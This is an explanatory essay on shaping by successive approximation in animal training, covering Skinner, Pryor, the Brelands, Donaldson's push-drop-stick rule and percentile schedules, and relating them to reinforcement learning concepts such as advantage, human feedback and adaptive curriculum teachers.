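# Shaping by successive approximation in animal training as a precedent for rewarding machine learners for improvement

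## What shaping is and what it means to reward improvement

Shaping is a method of teaching behaviour that the learner does not yet show. The trainer rewards anything a little closer to the target than the learner's usual behaviour, waits until the learner does that regularly, and then rewards only behaviour that is closer still. A dog can learn to settle on a mat this way. In *How to Teach a Dog 'Go to Your Place'*, a guide from the American animal welfare charity Best Friends, the trainer rewards the dog even for just looking at the mat, then for stepping towards it, and then for putting a paw on it. In Karen Pryor Academy's *Teach Settle on a Mat*, the trainer sounds a clicker, a small plastic noisemaker, when a paw lands on the mat, and then tosses a treat off the mat so that the dog has to leave and come back. Once the dog puts one paw on the mat every visit, the trainer waits for two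 before clicking, then three, then four. After that the trainer waits, silent and still, for the dog to sit, and finally for it to lie down.

The treat in this exercise is a reinforcer, meaning a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Food that a full dog ignores does not count, which is why the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals* (1951), advised readers to train a dog just before its dinner. The click is a marker, a brief signal that immediately follows the behaviour and that the trainer has already paired with food. The criterion is the standard a response must currently meet to earn the click. When the trainer raises the criterion from one paw to two, single paws stop earning food and the dog gradually gives them up, a weakening that psychologists call extinction. Shaping consists of reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour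 while ceasing to reinforce the earlier ones.

Shaping can produce new behaviour because no animal repeats itself exactly. In Skinner's example, a trainer teaches a dog to hold its head high by picking out a horizontal line on the far wall and reinforcing every movement that takes the head above it. Soon the head rises above the line more often, and the trainer switches to a slightly higher line. Each switch works because the dog's movements vary. A few pass the new line by chance, food makes them common, and the whole range shifts upwards. If none passed the new line, the trainer would have nothing to reward, and the learned behaviour would only weaken through extinction. Skinner warned that a dog that has learned to face a cupboard may stop facing it if the trainer waits too long for it to come nearer, in which case the trainer should go back to reinforcing the facing. The American Kennel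 Club likewise advises owners whose dog struggles with the mat to move back a step and practise.

### From the bowling pigeon to the clicker

In Skinner's early experiments, in the 1930s, rats pressed levers for food, which a machine delivered without anyone judging each movement. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), concludes that Skinner had apparently not hand-trained any of the behaviour he wrote about before 1943. A 1937 paper had given readers the opposite impression. Some forty years later, Skinner admitted that he had never shaped lever pressing by hand, but said "I was sure it could be done".

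Skinner first tried shaping in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where his group was doing secret wartime research on guidance systems controlled by pigeons. According to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, the group was waiting for government approval of its next steps and passed the time by trying to teach a pigeon to bowl. Skinner detached the switch of the automatic feeder and worked it by hand. He fed the bird when it looked at the wooden ball, then when it touched the ball, then when it pecked harder, and very quickly the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the compartment. The result "amazed us", Skinner wrote in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022) reproduces. The group already knew that food strengthens behaviour, but they had not seen a person watch an animal and change the criterion for food as the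 animal changed.

Peterson credits Skinner's 1951 article with the first use of the word "shaping" in print and the first printed description of a clicker as a training signal. The article also told readers that they could easily train a dog, although Skinner had probably never trained one this way himself. A writer for the magazine *LOOK* asked for proof and brought a young Dalmatian, Agnes, for him to train to run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge the height of her jumps. He used the flash of the photographer's camera as a marker, after first pairing it with cubes of beef. Agnes was running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson admires the feat but thinks luck played a part, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes probably gave the dog something to aim at. The session is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to train another dog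 or teach a less natural task.

One of the two students at the flour mill, Keller Breland, gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals for money. He and Marian Breland started a business in 1947. Breland and Breland (1951), in *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology*, describe its first products, which advertised animal feed for the food company General Mills. One hen played a five-note tune on a small piano, and a pig ran a vacuum cleaner and put dirty clothes in a hamper. In training the hens, the Brelands reinforced successive approximations to the finished act as well as its component parts. They claimed to train animals faster and more economically than traditional trainers, but they had a service to sell and gave no side-by-side comparison. They had better evidence that other people can learn the technique. Two instructors without a background in psychology, one of whom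 had repaired radios, learned most of it in a few weeks and went on to train new acts on their own.

Karen Pryor brought the method from marine parks to family dogs. In 1963 Pryor was at Sea Life Park in Hawaii, where, according to Whole Dog Journal's *Karen Pryor*, the new staff received a manual on training dolphins by Skinner's principles. *Function matters* (2018), a review of research on clickers, identifies Ron Turner as the manual's writer and notes that for decades after 1951 the technique stayed mostly among professionals. Pryor's book *Don't Shoot the Dog!* (1984) introduced it to the general public, and in 1992 and 1993 Pryor and the trainer Gary Wilkes gave seminars where dog trainers received clickers to take home. After Pryor died in January 2025, Improbable Research's *Sad news* (2025) described the book as being as much about dealing with people as with dogs.

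### Policy, value and advantage

Computer programs can also learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its choices to collect more. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a set of probabilities. The value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from then on if it keeps its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it should turn out, on average, than following the current policy in the same situation. In symbols, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of that situation.

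A simulated dog makes a single choice on each trial, with no later consequences. Wandering off earns 0, putting a paw on the mat earns 4 and lying on the mat earns 10. Early in training the dog mostly wanders off, and the value of its situation is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. Later it mostly lies down, and the new probabilities raise the value to 7.2.

| Action | Reward | Early probability | Early advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
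|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wander off | 0 | 70% | −1.5 | 10% | −7.2 |
| Put a paw on the mat | 4 | 25% | +2.5 | 30% | −3.2 |
| Lie on the mat | 10 | 5% | +8.5 | 60% | +2.8 |

The paw earns 4 at both times, but its advantage falls from 2.5 to −3.2. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would praise the paw in the early trials and object to it in the later ones. Lying down is the best thing the dog can do, but even that would bring less praise than before. Such feedback is an improvement-relative reward because it depends on how a response compares with the learner's current behaviour, whereas the 4 in the table measures absolute quality. The advantages in each column add up to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the responses, so a learner that doesn't change gains nothing on average from this feedback.

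*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), by MacGlashan and colleagues, proposes the advantage as a good model of the feedback that people give to programs, and presents a learning algorithm called COACH based on this idea. Feedback is policy-dependent when the feedback for an action changes with the learner's current policy. Clicker training is similar, since the trainer stops clicking for one paw once the dog does better. But a clicker trainer either clicks or stays silent, while an advantage has a size and can be negative.

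### Four practices that share a name

In animal training, shaping means raising the criterion for reward. When Skinner trained a dog, he kept the room and wall the same and raised only the line that the dog's head had to pass to earn a reward.

A trainer can also make the task itself harder in stages. In the later steps of AKC's mat lesson, the owner sends the dog to the mat from farther and farther away and then adds distractions, but the dog still has to do the same thing when it gets there. Machine learning researchers call such a planned series of tasks a curriculum. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) calls it "shaping" and studies a teacher program that sets the difficulty of a student's next task from the student's past successes and failures. A student might need this help because a long task is hard to complete by chance. If a trick consists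 of ten actions and an untrained learner has one chance in ten of getting each of them right, it will complete the whole trick about once in ten billion attempts.

A harder task is not always easy to distinguish from a higher criterion. In one of the tasks that Tong and colleagues use, the student performs a chain of actions and the teacher decides how many must be correct to earn the reward, so making the task harder means raising the criterion. The distinction is clearer when the surroundings change, as when a visitor walks in while the dog is on its mat.

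Programmers who work on reinforcement learning more often use "shaping" to mean adding bonus rewards to a program's reward function, the formula that sets the reward for each outcome. A program learning to escape a maze might get a small bonus whenever it moves nearer to the exit, on top of the reward for leaving. In one well-known version, the bonuses speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This works without anyone raising the standard for a reward, and the formula can stay the same from the first trial to the last. Tong and colleagues point out that the technique does not carry over to animal experiments, where the animal has to interrupt its behaviour to collect each reward.

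Finally, "shaping" can mean any live reward that a person gives to a program. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) present TAMER, a system in which a person watches a program work and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and, in each situation, takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone write that they use "shaping" as students of animal learning do, and they distinguish their method from those that merge the human's signal with the program's ordinary reward. But their definition requires only training through positive and negative signals, so it would include a person who approved only of perfect play from the start and never accepted an approximation. A successful experiment with live human reward therefore shows that people can train programs, but not whether they raised the criterion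 along the way.

### Three baselines for reward

Suppose a dog has been putting two paws on the mat and now puts down three. Whether the trainer should click depends on what they compare this attempt with.

One possible baseline is the learner's own recent performance. A dog that has been managing two paws earns a click for three. Experimenters can turn this into a fixed rule, the percentile schedule, which rewards a response if it beats a set share of the learner's latest ones. People may do something similar without a rule. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) traces COACH to the observation that trainers tend to give positive feedback when a program's decision improves on its recent ones, and are more likely to give negative feedback when it is worse. The advantage also uses this kind of baseline, because a learner's recent behaviour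 is a sample of its current policy.

Another baseline is the reward the learner expects. Researchers call the difference between the reward received and the reward expected the reward prediction error, and it doesn't directly measure the quality of the behaviour. If the dog has had a treat on each of its last ten visits, it expects another, and will be disappointed to get none even when the trainer had good reason to withhold it. Tong and colleagues' model predicts that an animal moved up to a harder task will receive less than it expects and lose some motivation, temporarily or, if the jump is too large, permanently. A trainer who rewards only improvement can therefore disappoint a learner that is performing as well as it did yesterday.

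A trainer's expectation can differ from the animal's previous best. A trainer who has taught many dogs and thinks this one should have all four paws on the mat by now may withhold the click for three, even if three is the best the dog has ever done. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that human trainers raise their standards as a program improves and want more from it for the same reward. Skinner described a domestic example in 1951. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet calls and responds only when the child raises its voice, so the child becomes louder. She gets used to the new level and again answers only the louder calls, so her rising expectation shapes a behaviour she never wanted.

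In Skinner's story the mother's expectation follows the child's recent behaviour, so an observer who recorded only the calls and the answers could not tell which of the two set the standard. The difference shows when somebody new takes over. An aunt visiting for the weekend meets the same child with the same record of shouting, but she is not used to the noise, so she may answer calls at a volume the mother no longer notices.

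## How trainers raise and lower the criterion

Unlike the mother in Skinner's story, who raised her criterion without meaning to, animal trainers raise theirs on purpose by repeating a short loop. In *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*, the trainer Bob Bailey (2019) begins with two questions, "what do I have?" and "what do I want?", and describes training as the path from one to the other. A trainer answers the first question by watching the animal before asking anything of it. The trainer then picks a criterion that some of the animal's behaviour already meets, rewards each response that meets it, and after a number of attempts raises, keeps or lowers the criterion.

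A dog that never spins in a circle still turns slightly to the right now and then. In *Dog Training 101*, the dog trainer Jean Donaldson (2018) first rewards those small turns, then only larger ones, until the dog completes the circle. Donaldson recommends always setting a criterion that the dog already meets often, which for a beginner means earning 8 to 12 rewards a minute. At lower rates, dogs get distracted or quit, and owners who have asked for too much conclude that the dog is stubborn.

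Holden Svirsky (2020), in *Setting the Right Criteria*, describes Guppy, a 70-pound shelter dog who jumped on everyone he met. To teach him to sit instead, the staff moved food over his head so that he would follow it with his nose and lower his hindquarters, but his rear never touched the floor. A vet ruled out pain, and people began to call him unintelligent or dominant. His trainers then lowered the criterion and rewarded him just for tilting his head up, then for holding it up for three seconds, then for bending his back knees slightly. After three ten-minute sessions he was sitting for food, and a few sessions later he sat when told to. This is a single case with no comparison dog, but Guppy had made no progress under the higher criterion.

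### Where the next step comes from

Raising the criterion means withholding food from behaviour that earned it a moment ago. This discourages the old behaviour and also makes the animal's behaviour more variable. Eckerman (1969), in *Variability of response location for pigeons responding under continuous reinforcement*, found that pigeons' pecks clustered most tightly when every peck earned food, and spread out when food became intermittent or stopped. A trainer who raises the criterion therefore gets a wider range of behaviour to choose from when it is most useful. For example, a dog that has been earning food for a quarter turn gets nothing, tries again a little differently, and sometimes turns farther.

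The same unrewarded attempts weaken the behaviour, so the trainer has limited time to catch a better attempt. To deal with this problem, one of Pryor's ten "laws of shaping" from 1984 told trainers to put the current behaviour on a variable schedule, rewarding it only some of the time, before raising the criterion. An animal that has learned to expect the odd unrewarded attempt should be less upset when the criterion goes up. Lori Chamberland's *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited* explains why she and Pryor later dropped this law. Their academy had come to teach trainers to reward every response that meets the current criterion. They argued that an animal already varies from one attempt to the next and a trainer's clicks are never perfectly timed, and that these accidents alone give the animal enough practice at trying again.

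Chamberland also rejects an older technique, "surfing the extinction bursts", in which trainers stopped rewarding a behaviour, waited for the frustrated animal to do it harder, faster or higher, and rewarded that. It can produce a more forceful response, but Chamberland says it slows learning and can make the animal aggressive or discourage it altogether. Eckerman's results with pigeons suggest that rewarding every success has a drawback, since steady reward reduces the variation in behaviour from which the next step must come. Chamberland thinks the drawback is small and that rewarding less often at every step would interrupt the session. That view rests on trainers' experience, and Chamberland gives no comparison of animals trained both ways.

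### Rules for moving up and down

Most of Pryor's original laws concern the criterion. Trainers should raise it in increments small enough that the animal always has a realistic chance of a reward, and should work on one aspect of the behaviour at a time. A trainer who demands that a spin be both faster and tighter will reward neither a fast wide spin nor a slow tight one, though each meets half the goal. When trainers add a requirement, they should temporarily relax the old ones. They should also plan ahead so that they know what to reward next if the animal improves suddenly. If the behaviour deteriorates, they should "go back to kindergarten" by quickly repeating all the earlier steps with easily earned rewards. The remaining laws are to keep one trainer per behaviour, switch procedures if the current one isn't working, never interrupt a session without good reason, and stop while things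 are going well.

A beginner who follows these laws still has to judge what counts as a small increment and when to make it. In Donaldson's method, the trainer instead writes down a series of steps in advance, practises in sets of five attempts, and counts successes to decide what to do next. The trainer moves to the next step after four or five successes ("push"), repeats the same step after three ("stick"), and goes back a step after two or fewer ("drop"). If the dog fails the same push twice, the trainer adds an intermediate step, which Donaldson calls a split. Experimenters can go further with percentile schedules, which compute the criterion itself from the learner's latest responses.

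In a hypothetical session, a trainer teaching a dog to spin plans steps at 45, 90 and 180 degrees, then adds one at 135 degrees along the way.

| Set | Turn required | Successes in 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 5 | Push |
| 2 | 90° | 3 | Stick |
| 3 | 90° | 4 | Push |
| 4 | 180° | 1 | Drop |
| 5 | 90° | 5 | Push |
| 6 | 180° | 1 | Second failed push, so split |
| 7 | 135° | 4 | Push |
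| 8 | 180° | 4 | Push |

The dog earns 27 treats in 40 attempts. If the session takes three minutes, that is nine treats a minute, which is within Donaldson's range. A trainer who had insisted on 180 degrees from the start might have rewarded only one attempt in five, or eight in all, and the dog would probably have left before the end.

Five attempts are a small sample, so luck affects every decision. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a dog that succeeds half the time will move up after 19% of sets and back after 50%. A dog that succeeds 80% of the time will move up after 74% and back after 6%. At a 60% success rate the three decisions are about equally likely, so a dog that had stopped learning would tend to hover around the step where it succeeds 60% of the time. Donaldson's glossary gives a stricter rule that moves the dog up only after five successes out of five, which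 the 80% dog achieves in 33% of sets. The stricter rule promotes fewer dogs by luck, but it also delays competent ones.

Donaldson says that trainers with excellent instincts can at best match the results of counting, and that everyone else does worse because people misjudge how well a session is going. This is plausible for beginners. An owner who thinks "he's got it" after one good spin would raise the criterion too early, and counting would prevent that.

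### Should a trainer ever lower the criterion?

Some trainers object to returning to an easier criterion. Susan Garrett (2023), in *Why You Should Change Your Strategy Rather Than Your Criteria*, calls it a huge mistake to do so in the middle of training because the dog is failing. Garrett competes in agility, a sport in which dogs weave in and out of a line of upright poles. When a nervous dog skips a few poles, its handler often praises it anyway to keep its spirits up. In Garrett's view, this rewards the dog for skipping poles, even though handlers say they are rewarding it for trying, because the dog can only connect the reward with what it did. She argues that if skipping is sometimes accepted, the dog will learn that it is always acceptable. She recommends keeping the criterion and changing the training strategy instead.

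Garrett instead keeps the standard fixed and changes the conditions. The handler calms the dog, moves the session somewhere dull (Garrett recommends the bathroom), and sets out only two poles, so that the dog earns its reward at least 80% of the time. If a dog keeps missing a target with its paws, the handler should use a bigger target. A puppy too floppy to sit up straight may earn food for a rough sit, provided the handler doesn't call it "sit".

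Donaldson would call two poles a drop or a split, so the trainers disagree partly over words. Both give a struggling dog something easier to do and reward the dog for doing it. They differ on whether the dog may earn food for a poor performance in the same setting and on the same cue as the full performance. Donaldson partly avoids attaching the cue to sloppy behaviour by adding it late, when the dog is well along in the plan and little of that behaviour remains.

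Pryor's side has meanwhile moved towards advising trainers to lower the criterion more often. *Recognizing New Criteria*, a column on her organisation's website, explains that in 2014 Pryor reworded the law about relaxing old requirements so that it applies whenever anything changes, not only when the trainer adds a requirement. A dog that sits perfectly in the kitchen may fail in the bedroom, beside another dog, or after somebody rearranges the furniture. The column treats each change as making the task harder without the trainer noticing, so lowering the criterion only compensates for it. Garrett would presumably answer that the trainer should take the other dog away. Neither side reports an experiment, and which of them is right may depend on whether the trainer can control the surroundings, since a shelter worker can't remove the other dogs the way an agility handler at home can remove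 ten poles.

### How large should a step be?

A 1980 experiment bears on the advice to take small steps. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at particular places within a strip ten inches wide. Only pecks in the current location earned grain, and the experimenters moved that location back and forth across the strip. They varied the size of each move from half an inch to three inches, and the number of rewards before the next move from 25 to 400.

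Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the pecking farther. Rapid steps did about as well as slow ones. The experimenters concluded that this kind of shaping is most efficient with quick and relatively large changes. For example, shifting the pecking by nine inches would take 7,200 rewards in 18 half-inch steps of 400 rewards each, but only 75 in three three-inch steps of 25 rewards each, provided the pigeon kept up.

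But pecking suits large steps unusually well. The pigeons already pecked, so they only had to do it somewhere else, and a peck in the wrong place takes a bird almost no effort. Guppy never put his rear on the floor, so waiting would not have given his trainers a sit to reward. A sensible trainer judges the size of a step by the learner's chance of passing it. By that measure, moving a peck three inches along a strip may be a smaller step than the last inch of a dog's first sit. Donaldson's rule already works this way, because a dog that passes easily moves up at once.

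Even at its most rapid, the experiment gave the pigeon 25 rewards at each step before moving on, whereas Donaldson's dog can move up after four. The results are good evidence against giving hundreds of rewards for a step the animal has already mastered, but they don't show whether a single set of five is enough.

### A model of the trainer's problem

Tong and colleagues studied when to raise or lower the criterion, using a simulated learner whose inner workings they could inspect. The task is their chain of *N* actions (ten in their main comparison), and a wrong action ends the attempt without reward. The teacher program sets the level *k*, the number of actions that must be correct. After each batch of attempts, it can raise the level by one, lower it by one or leave it alone, based only on the learner's successes and failures.

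The learner's chance of getting action *i* right is

σ(*q*ᵢ + ε), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *q*ᵢ is the value that the learner has come to attach to the action. It starts at zero and changes with experience. The constant ε is the learner's innate bias, which fixes how likely the correct action is before any training. A learner that starts out choosing evenly among ten possible actions has an ε of about −2.2 and one chance in ten. As Tong and colleagues set out in the appendix to their preprint, each time the learner takes a correct action it adjusts the value by

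*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ + α (*r* + *v*ᵢ₊₁ − *q*ᵢ).

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves, *r* is the reward just received, if any, and *v*ᵢ₊₁ is the value the learner expects from the next action in the chain. The term in brackets is a reward prediction error. Learning spreads backwards through the chain because reward arrives only at the end. The last action gains value first, then the one before it, because it now leads to a valuable action, and so on back to the first. Tong and colleagues call this a reinforcement wave.

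The first teacher program raises the level whenever the learner's success rate passes a threshold, and never lowers it. If it moves a learner from five actions to six, the learner performs the first five correctly but has to guess the sixth. Usually it guesses wrong and gets no reward. The fifth action then loses value because it no longer leads to reward, the fourth loses value because the fifth has, and an extinction wave travels back through the chain just as the reinforcement wave did. Even a short run of failures can undo learning at the start of the chain long after the failures have ended.

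The learner's innate bias matters so much because it affects how far the value of earlier actions falls before the next action earns a reward. Suppose the reward is 10, as in the study, the learning rate is 0.1, and the fifth action has reached its full value of 10. After the level goes up, that value falls by a tenth on each try until the sixth action earns a reward. A learner with a 15% chance of guessing the sixth action will need about seven tries on average. By then the fifth action is worth 4.8, and the learner still gets it right about 95% of the time. With a 5% chance, it will need about 20 tries. By then the fifth action is worth 1.2, and the learner gets it right only about 15% of the time, so it seldom reaches the sixth.

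In the simulations, the raise-only program worked well for learners with good starting odds but failed abruptly once ε fell below about −1.7 (a naive success rate of about 15% at each step). Below that point, the learner lost its earlier actions faster than it gained new ones. It might still have learned the chain eventually, but only from scratch, with no benefit from the easier levels.

To find out what a good teacher would do instead, Tong and colleagues built a teaching program that plans ahead. It keeps many simulated learners with different biases, learning rates and action values, and gives more weight to those that would have produced the successes and failures observed so far. It then simulates how they would respond to different sequences of levels and picks the next level expected to finish the training soonest. The program had no instruction to go back to easier levels, but it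 did so repeatedly. When the success rate collapsed, it lowered the level quickly and let the learner recover before raising it again. This stopped each extinction wave before it reached the start of the chain, and the program succeeded with learners at ε = −2, whose naive chance is about 12% and whom the raise-only program could not teach.

Planning took so much computation that the researchers could not run it for the hardest learners they considered, at ε = −3. They therefore distilled its behaviour into a simple rule with two inputs, the recent success rate and the change in that rate:

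- If the success rate is high, raise the level.
- If it is lower but the learner is still improving, stay at the same level.
- If it is lower and the learner is getting worse, go back a level.

An automatic search set the exact thresholds. The resulting rule performed about as well as the planner wherever both could run, and it still worked where planning was impractical.

This is close to push, drop, stick, but the two rules can give different results. If a dog gets nothing right in one set and two out of five in the next, Donaldson would go back a step, whereas the simulated teacher could stay at the current one because the dog is improving. Tong and colleagues point out that their framework could have produced a rule with a fixed lower threshold like Donaldson's, but the search selected one based on the change in success rate. A trainer who wanted to copy that rule would need a longer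 record than two sets of five, since a difference of one or two successes between sets is often luck. The program reduces the effect of luck by averaging many attempts and giving the latest ones more weight.

### Other teacher programs

Machine learning researchers had already proposed a different kind of teacher, one that maximises learning progress by giving the learner whichever task it is currently improving on fastest. Tong and colleagues compared their rule with four programs of this type and found that theirs did much better when the learner's starting odds were poor. One likely reason is that a learner shows no progress on a level it has never passed, even if a single lucky guess would be enough for it to start learning.

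*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) had reported a similar result with other tasks and learners. Its program picks tasks by how far the learner has mastered them, and it significantly outperformed programs based on learning progress, although it needs more information about how the tasks are related. Choosing practice by learning progress did better in *CANINE* (2026), a study on coaching visually impaired people to use a robot guide dog. A program that chose practice for the greatest expected progress brought 93.6% of simulated learners to proficiency in all 15 skills, a small advantage over the 90.2% reached by practising every skill equally. The learner in that study could work on many separate skills, so a poor choice wasted some practice, whereas a poor choice in a chain can destroy what the learner already knows.

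Tong and colleagues then applied their simple rule, without retuning it, to learners that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. In one task, the learner had to follow a winding, broken trail of odour across a flat surface and earned a reward only at the far end. The six levels of difficulty ranged from easy trails to long, curved ones with gaps. A learner that began on the hardest level had earned no rewards by the time the researchers stopped training. The rule beat both the raise-only program and a program that picked levels at random, though the raise-only program came fairly close, and its main problem was more forgetting. The rule also did better than the other programs when the learner had to find a hidden target from occasional faint cues. *GACL* (2025) describes a comparable pattern in robot training, where the teacher program first made tasks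 easier for a struggling learner, then made them harder once it became more proficient.

Another version of the rule adjusts the size of each step as well as its direction. With difficult learners, it first made its steps smaller, then moved up smoothly, and it again outperformed a program that could only raise the level. The researchers warn against making steps as small as possible, though, because the teacher must use some attempts to check whether the learner has passed each one. This fits the pigeon experiment, since small steps help learners that might fail on larger ones but slow down the rest.

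All of these learners were simulated. Tong and colleagues chose a rule that needs only successes and failures so that laboratories could use it on animals. They suggest, for example, mice learning to run down a virtual corridor, which train for weeks or months and which experimenters already move back a stage when they seem confused. But the researchers left animal tests to future work. The closest to such a test is *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* (2025), in which a program trains live mice in their home cages. The program fits a statistical model to each mouse's past choices, then picks the next trial that should bring the model closest to the desired behaviour. It selects individual trials, whereas Tong and colleagues' rule moves up and down a ladder of difficulty. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues,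 2026) provides evidence from people, though on a task without shaping by reward. When exceptions to a sorting rule were introduced gradually, 65% of people mastered both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% when the exceptions appeared at a constant rate.

### Animals that drift away from the target

In Tong and colleagues' simulated chain, a patient teacher can always succeed eventually, because the value of a wrong action stays at zero throughout. Training real animals is less reliable. By 1961 the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and they wrote less confidently than in their first article. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described animals that learned what their trainers wanted and then gradually stopped doing it, even though they could still earn food by doing it.

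In one case, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. They first rewarded it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they raised the criterion to dropping the coin into the box, the raccoon had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before releasing it. Then they required two coins. The raccoon spent seconds, even minutes, rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and this got worse with time although it earned no reward. The Brelands had to give up their planned display of a raccoon saving money in a piggy bank.

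Pigs started better but caused similar trouble. They learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each reward, and at first did so eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down. A pig would drop its coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and wasn't earning enough to eat. Hungrier pigs did this more persistently, although the Brelands had suspected that the cause was a lack of hunger.

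Chickens had to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide. Most learned quickly, but about one in five began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor. These birds nearly always started doing this only after the capsules began to roll down the slide towards them. Capsules that the trainer had placed there by hand hadn't provoked it.

The Brelands noticed that each animal had begun handling the objects the way its species handles food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. They called this "instinctive drift" and blamed three of psychologists' unstated assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought these cases were closer to Pavlovian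 conditioning, in which an animal responds to a signal for food much as it would to the food itself. On that account, an animal comes to root at or wash a coin that regularly precedes a meal. This would explain why the pigs got worse with practice, since every successful delivery paired the coin with food again.

Lowering the criterion might not help such an animal. The pigs had met theirs for weeks before they deteriorated, so too large a step is unlikely to have been the cause. A trainer who followed Tong and colleagues' rule would see the success rate fall and go back to a single coin, but a pig fed for carrying one coin would still be learning to associate coins with food. The Brelands don't report the result of going back to one coin, and they expressly declined to discuss remedies. They also reported no control groups and picked their cases from a larger number of failures, so a trainer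 can't learn from the article how often to expect the problem. Four out of five chickens did learn to deliver the capsules without trouble.

The article won the Brelands friends among biologists and other researchers who cared about differences between species, but some behaviour analysts felt betrayed. According to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Skinner at first thought the Brelands were abandoning the field, though he and they later made up. The Brelands had written that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, and they continued to use them with more attention to what each species was inclined to do. They had once wanted a chicken to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched at the floor instead. The Brelands kept the scratching, added a box that played a four-note tune,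 and exhibited the act as a dancing chicken.

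## Percentile schedules: rewarding a learner for beating its own recent record

Donaldson's push, drop, stick depends on a plan that the trainer writes in advance, and steps that suit one dog may be too large for another. A percentile schedule needs no such plan. It rewards a response for beating a set share of the learner's most recent responses, so the criterion automatically rises when the learner improves and falls when it gets worse. This is an exact form of improvement-relative reward, because whether a response is rewarded depends only on the learner's own record and two numbers chosen in advance, the share to beat and the number of recent responses to compare.

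### Separating a strict criterion from scarce food

The psychologist John Platt developed the first percentile schedules in the early 1970s to solve a problem for experimenters. In ordinary shaping, raising the criterion also makes rewards less frequent. Suppose a dog earns food for every sit longer than five seconds and succeeds eight times in ten. If the trainer then asks for ten seconds, the dog may succeed only twice in ten. The trainer can't tell whether the dog is reacting to the stricter standard or to the loss of three-quarters of its food. Scarce food alone can extinguish behaviour, and Eckerman found with pigeons that it also makes behaviour more variable.

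Platt (1973), in *Percentile Reinforcement*, argued that traditional methods of conditioning could not separate these two variables. Platt's solution was to set the criterion relative to the learner's current behaviour. If food always follows the best third of an animal's current responses, a beginner and an expert both earn food about a third of the time, and neither loses food by improving. An experimenter can also vary strictness alone. One group of animals might earn food for every response in their top tenth, and another for one in five responses in their top half. Both groups then earn food for 10% of their responses, so any difference in what they learn must come from the difference in strictness.

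In *Parametric manipulation of interresponse-time contingency independent of reinforcement rate*, Galbicka and Platt (1986) tied food more and more closely to long pauses between pigeons' pecks while holding the overall rate of food steady. The pigeons made long pauses more often and pecked more slowly at both rates of food tested. Strictness therefore changes behaviour even when the amount of food stays the same. More frequent food also generally made the birds peck faster.

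### How the rule works

Let *m* be the number of recent responses that the trainer keeps in memory, and let *w* be the share of responses that the trainer intends to reward. A new response earns a reward if it beats at least *k* of the last *m*, where

*k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *w*).

A trainer who wants a dog to sit for longer might remember the last nine sits and aim to reward half of future sits. Then *k* = 10 × 0.5 = 5, and a sit earns a click if it is longer than at least five of the last nine. Suppose those sits lasted 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 3, 11, 6 and 8 seconds, from oldest to newest. In order of length, they are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11. The fifth shortest is 6 seconds, so the next sit must last longer than 6 seconds to earn a click.

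The formula uses *m* + 1 because the next sit can fall in any of ten places among nine past sits, from shorter than all of them to longer than all of them. If the dog's behaviour isn't changing and no sit influences the next, the new sit is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Five of them lie above the fifth shortest sit, so the dog has an even chance of a click. In general, *m* + 1 − *k* of the *m* + 1 places earn a reward, and that fraction equals *w*. This doesn't depend on how good the dog is, so a puppy that sits for two seconds and an old dog that sits for two minutes will both earn food for about half of their sits.

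After each sit, the trainer adds it to the record, drops the oldest one and works out the criterion again. In a hypothetical continuation, the dog starts to sit for longer:

| Sit | Must last longer than | Lasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 6 s | 10 s | Click |
| 11th | 7 s | 4 s | No click |
| 12th | 6 s | 12 s | Click |
| 13th | 8 s | 7 s | No click |
| 14th | 7 s | 13 s | Click |
| 15th | 8 s | 9 s | Click |

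The 16th sit will have to last longer than 9 seconds, 50% longer than the 10th had to. The 7-second sit earned nothing, although it would have earned a click three sits earlier. The criterion fell twice, after the sits of 4 and 7 seconds, so the schedule has something like Donaldson's drop built in. The dog earned four clicks in six sits, slightly more than the intended half, because it was improving while the criterion was based on its earlier sits.

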